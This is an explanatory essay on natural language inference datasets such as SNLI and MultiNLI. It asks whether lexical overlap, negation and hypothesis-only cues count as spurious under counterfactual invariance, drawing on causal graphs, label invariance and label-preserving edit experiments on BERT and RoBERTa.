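# Whether lexical overlap, negation and hypothesis-only cues are spurious under a counterfactual criterion

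## Natural language inference and the three suspected cues

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one short text bears on the truth of another. A system receives a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, takes the premise as true, and picks one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis is then also true, *contradiction* if it is false, and *neutral* if the premise leaves the matter open. Older papers call the same task "recognizing textual entailment". NLI is appealing as a test of language understanding because it requires little else. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that the only hard part of the task is representing what sentences mean.

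The pairs below come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues released with *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015).

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | Entailment |
| An older and younger man smiling. | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. | Neutral |
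| A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | The man is sleeping. | Contradiction |

These relations are looser than the ones logicians study. A man can inspect a uniform at noon and sleep at midnight, so the third pair is a contradiction only if the reader assumes that both sentences describe the same man at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues discussed this difficulty using two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different ones. If readers always assume a single event, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a report of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court, but if they never do, they will find contradictions only between sweeping universal claims. SNLI tied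 both sentences to one photograph, which reduced the problem but did not entirely remove it. The correct label therefore depends partly on a convention about how to read the pair, and so does any judgment about what should affect the label.

### How workers wrote the hypotheses

For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues showed image captions from Flickr30k, without the photos, to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Using the caption and general knowledge of the world, the worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). About 2,500 workers produced some 570,000 pairs, and the labels were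 balanced because every premise got one hypothesis per label.

The Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI) of Williams and colleagues was built the same way from more varied material. The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government documents. Under the typical prompt, annotators had to write one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect.

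To check part of the data, both teams had four other workers label each pair in about a tenth of SNLI and in the development and test sets of MultiNLI. The official label was the one chosen by at least three of the five people, counting the pair's author. Only about 2% of the checked pairs in either corpus had no such majority.

That check catches wrong labels, but not hypotheses whose wording reveals the label. Such a pair can be correctly labelled, so the second set of workers will agree with the first. The procedure makes such wording likely because workers were given the label first and had to invent a sentence to fit it, many times over, for captions that were often similar. Workers doing this will develop habits, and if a habit goes with one label, the hypothesis's wording can help predict that label.

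Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for the traces by counting which words occur with which label. Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words, such as "animal" where the premise has "dog", and to leave out exact numbers and gender. Neutral ones add a detail that the premise leaves open, often a purpose or a cause. Contradictions tend to contain negation or to mention sleeping or cats (many of the original photos were of dogs). They named these patterns annotation artifacts, meaning cues that predict the label because of how the dataset was made. Some of the habits seem to come from the instructions, whose single example already contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about a stick. This is an inference from word counts, since nobody observed the workers, but the match is close enough to make it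 believable.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, offer a reason to doubt that hurried workers are to blame for SNLI's artifacts. They gave language models essentially the same instructions as the SNLI workers and kept the output of GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The models' hypotheses were also full of words that reveal the label, and negation was again common among the contradictions. The models favoured different words and phrases from the human writers. The training portion of GPT-4's hypotheses contained the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict the activity in the caption. One of Llama's typical words for neutral hypotheses, "catch", came from the example in the prompt. Language models learn from human text, perhaps including SNLI itself, so their output is hardly independent evidence. Proebsting and Poliak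 found little word overlap between the new hypotheses and the original ones, which is evidence against direct copying but doesn't rule out subtler influence. Still, the most likely explanation is that writing hypotheses for an assigned label produces artifacts whether the writer is a person or a model.

### Shared words, negation, and the hypothesis alone

Here, a *cue* is any property of the input that helps predict the label, whether or not a model should be allowed to use it. Three cues have attracted most of the suspicion.

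The first cue is lexical overlap, the words that the premise and the hypothesis share. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) illustrates it with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The premise entails the hypothesis and contains all its words. If the two nouns in the premise are swapped, giving "The actor was paid by the judge", it still contains all the hypothesis's words but no longer entails it. A system that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words gets the first pair right and the second wrong. McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, in which rules of this kind give the right label for half of the pairs and the wrong label for the other half.

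Such rules usually work in the corpora. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. They suspect that workers wrote many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the caption. Even without this habit, there would probably be some link between overlap and entailment, because shortening a sentence often produces one that follows from it. For example, if angry tourists helped the lawyer, then tourists helped the lawyer.

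Negation is the second cue. One SNLI premise describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. A worker wrote the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" to contradict it. In the large share of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak counted, 93% of the hypotheses with the word "Nobody" were contradictions. But a premise can also entail a negated hypothesis. "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" entails "The women are not in their living room", and a model that has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "not" will get that pair wrong.

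The third cue is the hypothesis taken alone. Without reading the premise, one can guess that "The man is sleeping", from the table above, is probably a contradiction. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model that never sees the premise and found that on several datasets it did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. They also suggested why sleeping so often signals contradiction. Flickr captions mostly describe people doing something, and a worker can easily contradict such a caption by saying the person is asleep. If the premise were about a man dozing in a hammock, the same hypothesis would be an entailment.

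A correct guess from the hypothesis alone can come from knowledge of the world as well as from a worker's habit. In one dataset that Poliak and colleagues examined, one hypothesis is that a campaign was sentient, which a reader can reject without seeing the premise. They were more lenient towards guesses of this sort than towards those based on statistical irregularities in the data. Using world knowledge might count as part of understanding language, even if it misses the point of a task about two texts.

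Lexical overlap is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis, so a model that sees only the hypothesis cannot use it. A "not" in the hypothesis is one of the things that make the hypothesis alone informative, along with the word "sleeping", sentence length and any other feature a model uses. A researcher can change the word "not", but the hypothesis-only cue has no single word to change because it includes everything the hypothesis reveals about the label. This will make it the most awkward of the three cues to test.

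### Predicting the answer and mattering to it

The fact that a cue predicts the label is weak evidence that a model should use it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) illustrates this with film reviews that a model has to classify as positive or negative. Suppose that reviews mentioning "Titanic" are mostly positive because the search engine that supplied them tends to return favourable reviews for famous films. The title then predicts the label, but replacing it with another title would not change how much the reviewer likes the film. This is *confounding*, in which two things are associated because they share a common cause, here the way the reviews were gathered, and neither affects the other.

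The word "not" may predict negative reviews just as well, but removing it from "The film is not good" makes the review positive. Competent readers rely on the word, and a model that ignored it would do worse. The model should not rely on "not" alone, though, because it would then misread "not bad". The division between the two kinds of cue is not always clear. Joshi and colleagues mention a review that describes a film as "on a similar level as Titanic", where the opinion depends entirely on the title.

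For NLI, the important case is a word that affects the label through its meaning and is also overrepresented under that label because of how workers wrote the examples. "Not" can turn an entailment into a contradiction, and workers also tended to use it when they had to write a contradiction. The count of "not" among contradictions combines the two effects, and further counting in the same corpus can't separate them. The same is true of "animal". Gururangan and colleagues list it among the artifacts of SNLI, but they also point out that inferring "animal" from "dog" is a sound inference which a model ought to learn. In their view, artifacts don't make any individual example incorrect. The bamboo-stick pair is a contradiction, and the problem is that the sample has too many contradictions of that type.

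### Who decides what should not matter

Joshi and colleagues observe that researchers have applied the word "spurious" to any feature that domain experts judge a model should not rely on. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) describe invariance tests, which also depend on a person's judgement. A researcher changes a property of the text that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label, then checks whether the prediction stays the same.

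Some cues are uncontroversially spurious. Feder and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts diagnoses from patient records at several hospitals and relies on each hospital's formatting, which is not a symptom. Reasonable people can disagree about whether negation in NLI is spurious. One argument that it is spurious is that the association comes from crowdsourcing, since Feder and colleagues note that negation words go with contradiction in crowdsourced training data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. The argument against is that removing "not" from a sentence changes what it claims, wherever the sentence came from.

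The counterfactual criterion makes the dispute more precise by counting a cue as spurious if changing it, with all else held fixed, should leave the answer unchanged. It doesn't specify who decides that a cue should not matter, or on what grounds. It also leaves open what "all else" includes, which is hard to settle even in simple cases. Converting a text from American to British English obviously means replacing "colors" with "colours", but Feder and colleagues ask whether "congress" should then become "parliament". The answer depends on whether one thinks a text's country of origin shapes its content or only its spelling.

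Researchers noticed such cues before SNLI existed. Gururangan and colleagues note that Lai and Hockenmaier showed in 2014 that negation and word overlap predict the labels in SICK, a smaller NLI dataset. The main findings on SNLI and MultiNLI followed in 2018 and 2019 and concern word-count classifiers and early neural networks, up to BERT, which newer models have since superseded. Researchers still suspect these cues. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write an NLI benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures. They told it not to write contradictions by simply adding "not" or "no", or entailed hypotheses with high word overlap. They then removed pairs that a simple word-based classifier could label correctly and had the model write replacements. This guards against the shortcut, but it also makes a very ordinary way of contradicting someone rare in the benchmark,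 which is a loss if one thinks that handling "not" is part of the task.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, met the same difficulty in question answering. They audited SNLI, MultiNLI and a dozen other benchmarks for surface features such as negation, hedging and length. Their main target was TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common human falsehoods. They removed from it the question-and-answer pairs in which these features best separated true answers from false ones. Negation was the strongest feature. They concede that a negative answer is often appropriate because the questions are about popular misconceptions, but they argue that surface features should not reveal so much about which answers are true in a general-purpose test of truthfulness. That is an argument about what a benchmark is for, and one can accept it while holding that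 the "no" in a true answer matters a great deal.

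## The counterfactual criterion and what it means to change only the cue

An invariance test might check whether a program that rates restaurant reviews changes its score when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) turned this informal test into a mathematical definition in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*.

### The definition

The definition concerns an input text *X*, its correct label *Y*, and a predictor *f*, which takes a text and returns a predicted label. Veitch and colleagues add a variable *Z* for information that should not influence the prediction, such as the cuisine. *Z* may well influence the text, since someone who has eaten at a Mexican restaurant will write about Mexican food. They write *X*(*z*) for the text that would have existed if *Z* had taken the value *z* and all else had stayed the same. The predictor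 is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

for all values *z* and *z*′, apart from cases that have probability zero.

An edited review is an attempt to write one of these other texts by hand. Such attempts are necessary because the same diner never writes both reviews of the same evening. Ordinary data provide only indirect evidence. An invariant predictor must satisfy certain statistical independences, which differ with the causal structure of the task. But Fawkes (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, showed that satisfying these independences does not limit how far a predictor can be from invariance.

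Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts according to cause and effect to work out what an invariant predictor may use. One of their examples is a program that predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, where *Z* is the reviewer's sentiment. The table uses their example and adds the emoticon.

| Part of the text | Does *Z* influence it? | Does it influence *Y*? | In a product review |
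|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected part | No | Possibly | The topic |
| Inert part | Possibly | No | An emoticon that readers ignore |
| Overlapping part | Yes | Yes | Length and detail, if enthusiastic reviewers write more and readers find that helpful |

These parts need not correspond to particular words. The division assumes that the text influences the label. In tasks where the label influences the text instead, the overlapping part is whatever both *Z* and *Y* influence.

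A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the unaffected part. It has to ignore the overlapping part even if that part would help in every setting where someone might use the predictor. In an extreme case from a proof by Veitch and colleagues, the whole text is a copy of *Z* and the label is a copy of the text. A predictor that uses the text can always be right, but an invariant one has to give the same answer every time. Invariance is therefore worth requiring only if *Z* is irrelevant, and the definition provides no way to tell whether it is.

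*Z* and *Y* can be associated in the data for several reasons. One is a real effect through the overlapping part, as when enthusiasm leads reviewers to write in more detail, which earns them helpful votes. Another is confounding, which would occur if books got warmer reviews than clothes and people who buy books also clicked "helpful" more often. A third is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then horror will predict high ratings in the dataset. Veitch and colleagues call the decision about whether any of these dependences is spurious "a problem-specific judgement that must be made by each analyst". A film's genre might be a reasonable basis for guessing a reviewer's opinion in one application but not in another.

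They single out one special case. An association is *purely spurious* if someone who already knew *Z* and the unaffected part of the text would learn nothing more about *Y* from the rest of it. Informally, the unaffected part would be enough to estimate the label if the non-causal link between *Z* and *Y* did not exist. The informal version is the safer guide when the cue is a single word. If *Z* records only whether "not" is present, then *Z* and the other words determine the entire text, so the formal condition holds automatically, even if "not" decides the label.

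### Whether the correct label changes too

Invariance is a condition on predictions, and its equation does not contain the true label, *Y*. Veitch and colleagues point out that the intuition behind stress tests is about how the true label behaves when the text changes. It is acceptable for "Mexican" and "Indian" to get the same score because the reviewer likes the food equally in both sentences.

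A predictor has counterfactual invariance if its output stays the same when only the cue changes, and a task has label invariance if the *correct* label does. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses label invariance to distinguish two words that might both predict a favourable review. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually preserves the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A model is at fault if its prediction changes after the first replacement or stays the same after the second.

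Suppose a researcher takes 100 NLI pairs that a model labels correctly, removes the negation from each hypothesis, and asks people to label the edited pairs.

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label stays the same | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Correct label changes | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The model changed its answer on 62 of the 100 edited pairs. If we considered only the predictions, we would count all 62 as failures of invariance. In 56 of them the model was right to change its answer, provided that it moved to the new correct label. In the other six it was wrong to change, because the original answer was still correct. The model also made 14 errors by keeping its original answer when removing the negation had made that answer wrong. A perfectly invariant model would get 70 of the 100 pairs wrong.

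If the edit had instead replaced one town's name with another throughout each pair and left all 100 correct labels the same, all 62 changes in prediction would have been faults. An invariance test can therefore reveal a fault only where label invariance holds. Joshi and colleagues make this point about negation: a prediction should often change when "not" disappears, so the change isn't evidence that the model is fragile. The 70 pairs in the second row need what Feder and colleagues describe as a sensitivity test, in which a researcher makes a minimal edit that changes the correct label and checks that the prediction changes with it.

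Label invariance has to come from knowledge of the task. Eisenstein argues that without such knowledge there is no meaningful definition of spuriousness. He also argues that the criterion does not single out negation. His toy language has sentences made of a subject, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective, such as "the pizza wasn't delicious". Changing either the verb or the adjective can reverse the sentiment, so the label is not invariant to either, and the criterion gives no reason to suspect "wasn't" more than "delicious". Researchers have suspected negation more, and Eisenstein thinks this needs a separate justification. He suggests that one might be found by considering many tasks at once and preferring each word to be directly informative about only a few labels.

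### Three ways to remove a "not"

For some artificial cues, changing only the cue is easy. Veitch and colleagues took clothing reviews and attached one of two meaningless endings to every "the" and "and", so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". They then sampled the reviews so that the ending predicted the rating. Swapping the endings produces exactly the text that would have existed if the other ending had been chosen, and the correct rating stays the same. Their best model changed its predicted label for 1.4% of the reviews after the swap. For natural reviews, they had to swap positive and negative adjectives from a list, which gave them only a limited set of counterfactual pairs.

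Ordinary words are harder to change in isolation because they are connected to their neighbours by grammar and meaning. Feder and colleagues mention turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping everything else constant, a task that even a fluent writer would struggle to make sense of. A researcher might mean at least three different things by removing negation, although it looks simpler.

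A label-preserving edit removes the cue while keeping the meaning relation between the two texts. A free replacement swaps the cue for any other wording that fits, even if the meaning changes. The third possibility is to intervene on the process that produced the text, by imagining what the writer would have written without using negation. All three are easy to try on a pair from Joshi and colleagues, with the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", and the label "contradiction". The edited hypotheses below are invented.

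| Edit | New hypothesis | Correct label | Why the label is what it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving edit | The differential will stay the same. | Contradiction | The editor rejects any wording that changes the relation |
| Free replacement | The differential will certainly grow. | Entailment | The new word reverses the claim |
| Intervention on the writing process | The differential shrinks to nothing within a month. | Contradiction | The worker still has to write something false |

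Under the free replacement, negation affects the label, so it is not spurious for this pair. The label stays the same under the other two edits, but for different reasons. The label-preserving edit keeps the contradiction because the editor looked for a sentence that would keep it, so it shows only one thing about the task, that English has another way to contradict the premise.

The intervention on the process is closest to the formal definition, in which *X*(*z*) is the text that would have existed under a different value of *Z*. When Veitch and colleagues applied their method to MultiNLI, they used the presence of a negation word in the hypothesis as a proxy for whether the author intended to use negation. Crowdworkers were instructed to write a false sentence before they wrote the hypothesis. A worker with the same premise and instruction who preferred not to negate would have written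 some other false sentence, and the label would still be contradiction. On this reading, negation looks like a habit of style. Feder and colleagues make the same assumption in their example of hospital records, where the counterfactual record is the one that another hospital would have produced for the same diagnosis.

That verdict depends on holding the assigned label fixed. Suppose a financial adviser wrote "The differential will not grow" because she believed it, and someone later paired the sentence with the premise. If she hadn't wanted to deny anything, she might have said that the differential would grow, or talked about something else, and the label could then have been anything. Whether to hold the label fixed depends on the causal graph of the task.

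The three edits also differ in what they reveal about a model. For example, a model might answer "contradiction" whenever it finds "not" and "entailment" otherwise. The label-preserving edit exposes this model, which now gives the wrong answer to "The differential will stay the same". The free replacement does not, because it changes the correct answer to entailment, which the model gets right by accident. The intervention on the process also exposes this model, but with a real model the result would be harder to interpret, because the new sentence has a different verb, a new time limit and a different length, and any of these might explain a change in the prediction. Feder and colleagues warn that people or programs that rewrite NLI pairs without negation may find another shortcut.

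Even the free replacement can mean more than one edit. Feder and colleagues explain an assumption called *consistency*, which fails when a treatment has several hidden versions with different effects. Their example is an online forum where users can show a female icon. If red and blue versions of the icon have different effects on a post's popularity and nobody records the colour, then there is no single "effect of the female icon". "Removing the negation" has the same problem, because replacing one word can produce either "The differential will certainly grow", which follows from the premise, or "The differential will hardly grow", which contradicts it.

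Joshi and colleagues deal with this by averaging over the words that fit the gap, and suggest using a masked language model, which is trained to fill blanks, to supply the candidates. The result then depends on the model's word probabilities. They reason similarly about lexical overlap. Starting from "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the entailed hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", they change one word of the hypothesis at a time. Replacing "doctor" with "guard", "actor" with "teacher" or "paid" with "liked" makes the pair neutral, but replacing "The" with "An" keeps the entailment. They conclude that overlap usually matters to the label because a random replacement is more likely to change the meaning than to preserve it. This is reasonable for random replacements, but an editor who used only synonyms would reach the opposite conclusion from the same pair.

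### An automated test with label-preserving edits

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a procedure that finds candidate cues without a person choosing them, then uses label-preserving edits to test whether a trained model relies on them. For NLI, they first showed GPT-4o 5,000 MultiNLI pairs in small batches, without the labels, and asked for superficial patterns. GPT-4o had to write each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. One rule is true if the premise and hypothesis share more than two distinct words. Another is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 listed negations.

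GPT-4o produced 625 candidate rules, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether each rule was statistically associated with one of the labels, repeated the test on held-out pairs, and selected ten rules. Three measure word overlap and predict entailment. Six involve negations or absolute words such as "always" and predict contradiction. The last predicts neutral when the hypothesis is more than one and a half times as long as the premise.

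A rule can predict labels in the data without the model using it. Ravuru and Srivastava first looked at pairs where the cue was present but its usual label was wrong, and found that the models chose that label too often for all ten cues. They then had GPT-4o edit pairs so that the rule no longer applied. They told it to keep the relation between the texts the same and not to simply swap in a synonym that the rule didn't list. The Python code checked that the cue was gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the edited pair without being shown the intended label, and the edit counted only if the labels matched. If an edit failed, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again.

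For each accepted edit, they compared the probability the tested model gave the cue's usual label before and after the edit. They counted a cue as exploited if this probability fell by more than three percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. They trained two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, three times each, and the verdicts were the same every time.

| Cue | Usual label | Average shift (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
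|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | −15.0 | Exploited | Exploited |
| Over 50% word overlap | Entailment | −13.2 | Exploited | Exploited |
| Over 40% overlap, counting all the words in both texts | Entailment | −11.4 | Exploited | Exploited |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.9 | Exploited | Exploited |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one of the texts | Contradiction | −8.6 | Exploited | Exploited |
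| Long hypothesis | Neutral | −11.1 | Exploited | Exploited |
| Three narrower combinations involving negation or absolute words | Contradiction | −6.7 to −10.1 | Exploited | Not exploited |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.4 | Not exploited | Not exploited |

The shifts are evidently BERT's, since Ravuru and Srivastava say that RoBERTa moved by less than three points on the three combinations that only BERT exploited. A strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use a cue, but the last row, which they emphasize, is poor evidence for this. Its cue had the strongest statistical association with its label of all ten, and neither model passed the threshold for exploiting it. However, the average shift was nearly as large as the one for negation in the hypothesis, and it failed the significance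 test with only 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation. By their own calculation, a test of this size had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect like the one they observed.

They also ran the procedure on two datasets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, using one training run of BERT. In each dataset, the procedure found ten strongly predictive cues, mostly lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb". Enough reviews contained these cues to test five in SST-2 and eight in IMDB. None of the tested cues counted as exploited, and the average shifts were below one percentage point.

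The sentiment result means that BERT doesn't need particular words like "terrible" to recognize an opinion, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores them. The edit had to remove the word and keep the review negative, so the edited review expressed a negative opinion in some other way, which BERT still recognized. When Ravuru and Srivastava instead erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that corresponded to these cues, accuracy on IMDB fell from about 92% to 72%. Replacing "terrible" with any adjective that fits would presumably have changed many predictions, but also many of the correct labels.

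### What an edit can establish if it has to keep the label

GPT-4o is instructed to keep the relation between the texts the same, and Qwen3-32B screens out edits that change it. The correct label stays the same within the accepted pairs because the procedure discards the cases where it changes. Label invariance is therefore an assumption of this kind of experiment, and the results can't also be evidence for it. The same procedure could find many ways to rephrase the word "entails" in a logic textbook, so finding such rephrasings doesn't show that a cue is spurious.

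Ravuru and Srivastava sometimes write as though their experiment showed more than it did. They attribute the difference between their NLI and sentiment results to sentiment words being how the label appears on the surface of the text, while overlap and negation are "logically independent" of the inference relation. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. "Not" reverses the meaning of a hypothesis, so it is at least as relevant to entailment as "terrible" is to a reviewer's opinion. No label follows from the presence of "not" alone, but that is weaker than logical independence, and it is also true of "terrible", since a reviewer can write that a film was not terrible.

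The best reply is that the edits are meant to test whether the *model* relies on the cue, and for this purpose it helps that the correct label stays fixed. If a pair is a contradiction both before and after the edit, a competent reader should give the same answer both times. A model that becomes less confident has depended on the wording in a way that the task didn't require. One can accept this without deciding whether negation is spurious, and even while believing that "not" is essential in most of the sentences where it occurs. In the invented table of 100 pairs, this procedure covers only the first row, where a changed prediction is always a fault.

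I see no reason to doubt the logic of this reply, but how much it supports depends on whether the edits left the label unchanged.

A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits, five for each cue, and judged that 45 had kept the original relation. In the other five the relation had drifted towards neutral, for instance because "never" had become "rarely", though these also passed on a more permissive reading. If a tenth of the edits made a pair neutral, and the model's confidence in the original label fell from 100% to zero each time, the average would fall by ten points without any misuse of the cue. That is an upper bound, and the true figure is probably much lower. All three shifts for overlap exceed this bound but the shift for negation (7.9 points) does not, so the evidence about overlap is more secure.

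The edits also have to remove the cue, and for negation it isn't obvious what counts as removal. Ravuru and Srivastava give an example whose original hypothesis denies that Nepalese temples may take the pagoda form, on the grounds that no one knows the style. In the accepted edit, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The rule lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the code counts the negation as removed, though a reader would say it is still there. The measured shift in such a case reflects the model's reliance on certain negation words and is weak evidence of how it handles denial.

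Some of the shift may come from the replacement wording. If a model handles "stay the same" less reliably than "not grow", its confidence could fall because of the new phrase. Ravuru and Srivastava test whether each shift differs from zero, not whether it exceeds the shift from an equally large rewrite that leaves the cue in place. The sentiment results are somewhat reassuring, since rewriting reviews barely affected BERT's confidence, but recognizing an opinion is easier than comparing two sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property of the text fixed. They also treat each shift as an upper limit on a single cue's contribution, because GPT-4o removed several cues at once when a pair contained more than one.

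Results on HANS, a test set in which high overlap is misleading half the time, are better evidence that BERT relies on overlap than the edits are, because the labels in HANS don't depend on GPT-4o's edits or Qwen's judgement of them. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT with a method that discounts what a small model can predict from the cues alone, its accuracy on HANS rose from about 52% to 65%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by at most slightly more than a point.

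Ravuru and Srivastava report how many edits they accepted for each cue, but not what share of all attempts this was. The pairs that dropped out of the experiment probably include those where nobody could remove the cue without changing the label, which are the pairs where the cue matters most to the task. To find out how common these pairs are, a researcher would have to make the edits without any instruction to keep the label, then ask people to label the results.

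## How the causal graph of the task depends on what entailment means

A researcher who edits a hypothesis and asks people to relabel the pair assumes that the label depends on the text. In SNLI, the text depended on the label, because crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to fit assigned labels. A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which, can represent either order. The direction of the arrow between text and label determines whether removing a "not" could change the label.

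### The writer's graph and the reader's graph

In the writer's graph, arrows run from the premise and the assigned label to the hypothesis. The worker's habits, such as a tendency to use "not", also influence the hypothesis. No arrow runs into the label, because the researchers fixed it before the worker wrote anything. The label and the premise are also unconnected, because workers wrote one hypothesis per label for every caption.

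In the reader's graph, arrows run from the premise and the hypothesis to the label. The label here is the judgement of an annotator who has read both texts, so it also depends on what she knows and how she understands her instructions.

Suppose someone changes the hypothesis in the pair about the woman selling bamboo sticks from "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" to "A woman is taking money for her sticks". In the writer's graph the label is still "contradiction", because it records what the worker had to write, which a later edit can't change. In the reader's graph the label changes, because no reasonable annotator would say that the new sentence contradicts the caption.

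Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, give a rule for choosing the causal direction. If people produced the input from the output, or the output from the input, whichever came first is usually the cause. The rule is based on interventions. A different cause might have led the annotators to produce a different effect, but changing the effect afterwards does not change the cause. In summarization, the article comes first and causes the summary. In review classification, the reviewer's opinion comes first and causes the text.

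In some tasks, the causal direction depends on how the data were collected. If writers state their intent before writing, the intent causes the text, but if other people read the text and label its intent, the text causes the label. Jin and colleagues make the same point about question answering. SQuAD's annotators wrote questions about passages they already had, while Natural Questions starts from search queries and adds the answers later. Their table of typical tasks leaves out NLI, but SNLI resembles the intent example and has both kinds of label.

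SNLI's training set has about 550,000 pairs, and other workers checked only about 37,000 of them. The remaining 93% have only the label that the writer was given, so the writer's graph describes them well. Other workers checked every pair in the development and test sets, so four of the five votes on each of those pairs came from people who had only read it. A model therefore learns mostly from writers' labels but is scored mostly against readers' labels.

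In the pairs that Bowman and colleagues had annotators check, the majority chose the writer's label 91.2% of the time and a different one 6.8% of the time. The writers' own labels counted as votes, so these figures slightly overstate the agreement.

The agreement is high partly because a competent writer imagines a reader. To write something definitely false about a caption, a worker has to think of a sentence, judge how someone else would take it, and discard it if it might be true. Bowman and colleagues observed that the hypotheses tended to be as short as possible while still allowing a clear judgement. The writing process therefore includes part of the reader's causal graph, which is one reason Eisenstein can describe the direction of causation in such tasks as "somewhat vexed".

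The causal direction matters in practice if Jin and colleagues are right about *independent causal mechanisms*, the principle that the process producing a cause carries no information about the process that turns it into an effect. A model that predicts effects from causes should keep working when the causes change, whereas a model that predicts causes from effects may not. In NLI, the way readers judge pairs should stay the same when new people write the sentences. The link between "not" and contradiction comes from how writers turn labels into sentences, so a different group of writers or prompt could change it.

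Jin and colleagues found that more than 100 published results on learning from unlabelled data, and 30 on adapting models to new domains, are consistent with the principle. This is suggestive, but the tasks differ in many ways besides causal direction. Jin and colleagues also concede that the principle is doubtful when the person asking a question knows who will answer it, as in a classroom, and SNLI's writers were in a similar position.

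### What each graph requires of a model's predictions

Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary, unedited data. If the label causes the text, as in the writer's graph, predictions must be independent of the cue *within each label*:

*f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "given". If the text causes the label, and the cue and the label are associated through confounding but not through selection, predictions must be independent of the cue *overall*:

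*f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*

The conditions differ because an invariant predictor uses only the part of the text that the cue does not influence. In the writer's graph, this part is associated with the cue because both are associated with the label, and the association disappears once the label is known. In the reader's graph with confounding, the two are not associated, but comparing only pairs with the same label would create an association. If a pair is a contradiction and the common cause doesn't explain it, that part of the text is more likely to explain it.

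The two conditions make very different demands about negation. Consider 900 invented pairs with balanced labels.

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains negation | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| No negation | 280 | 280 | 240 | 800 |

A model that labels all 900 pairs correctly satisfies the within-label condition, because it predicts the same label for every pair with a given true label, whether or not the hypothesis contains negation. But it fails the overall condition, because it predicts "contradiction" for 60% of the hypotheses with negation and only 30% of the rest. To satisfy the overall condition with as few mistakes as possible, it would have to mislabel 30 of the 60 contradictions whose hypotheses contain negation, 15 as entailment and 15 as neutral.

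Under the narrower within-label condition, the model's errors must not depend on negation. A model that answered "contradiction" for every hypothesis with negation would violate this condition by getting the 40 negated entailments and neutral pairs wrong. A model may still use the meaning of "not". As Fawkes's result implies, a model can also easily satisfy the condition without being invariant. If negated entailments are harder to understand, the condition can be unfair to a careful model, which will make more mistakes on them and appear to misuse the cue.

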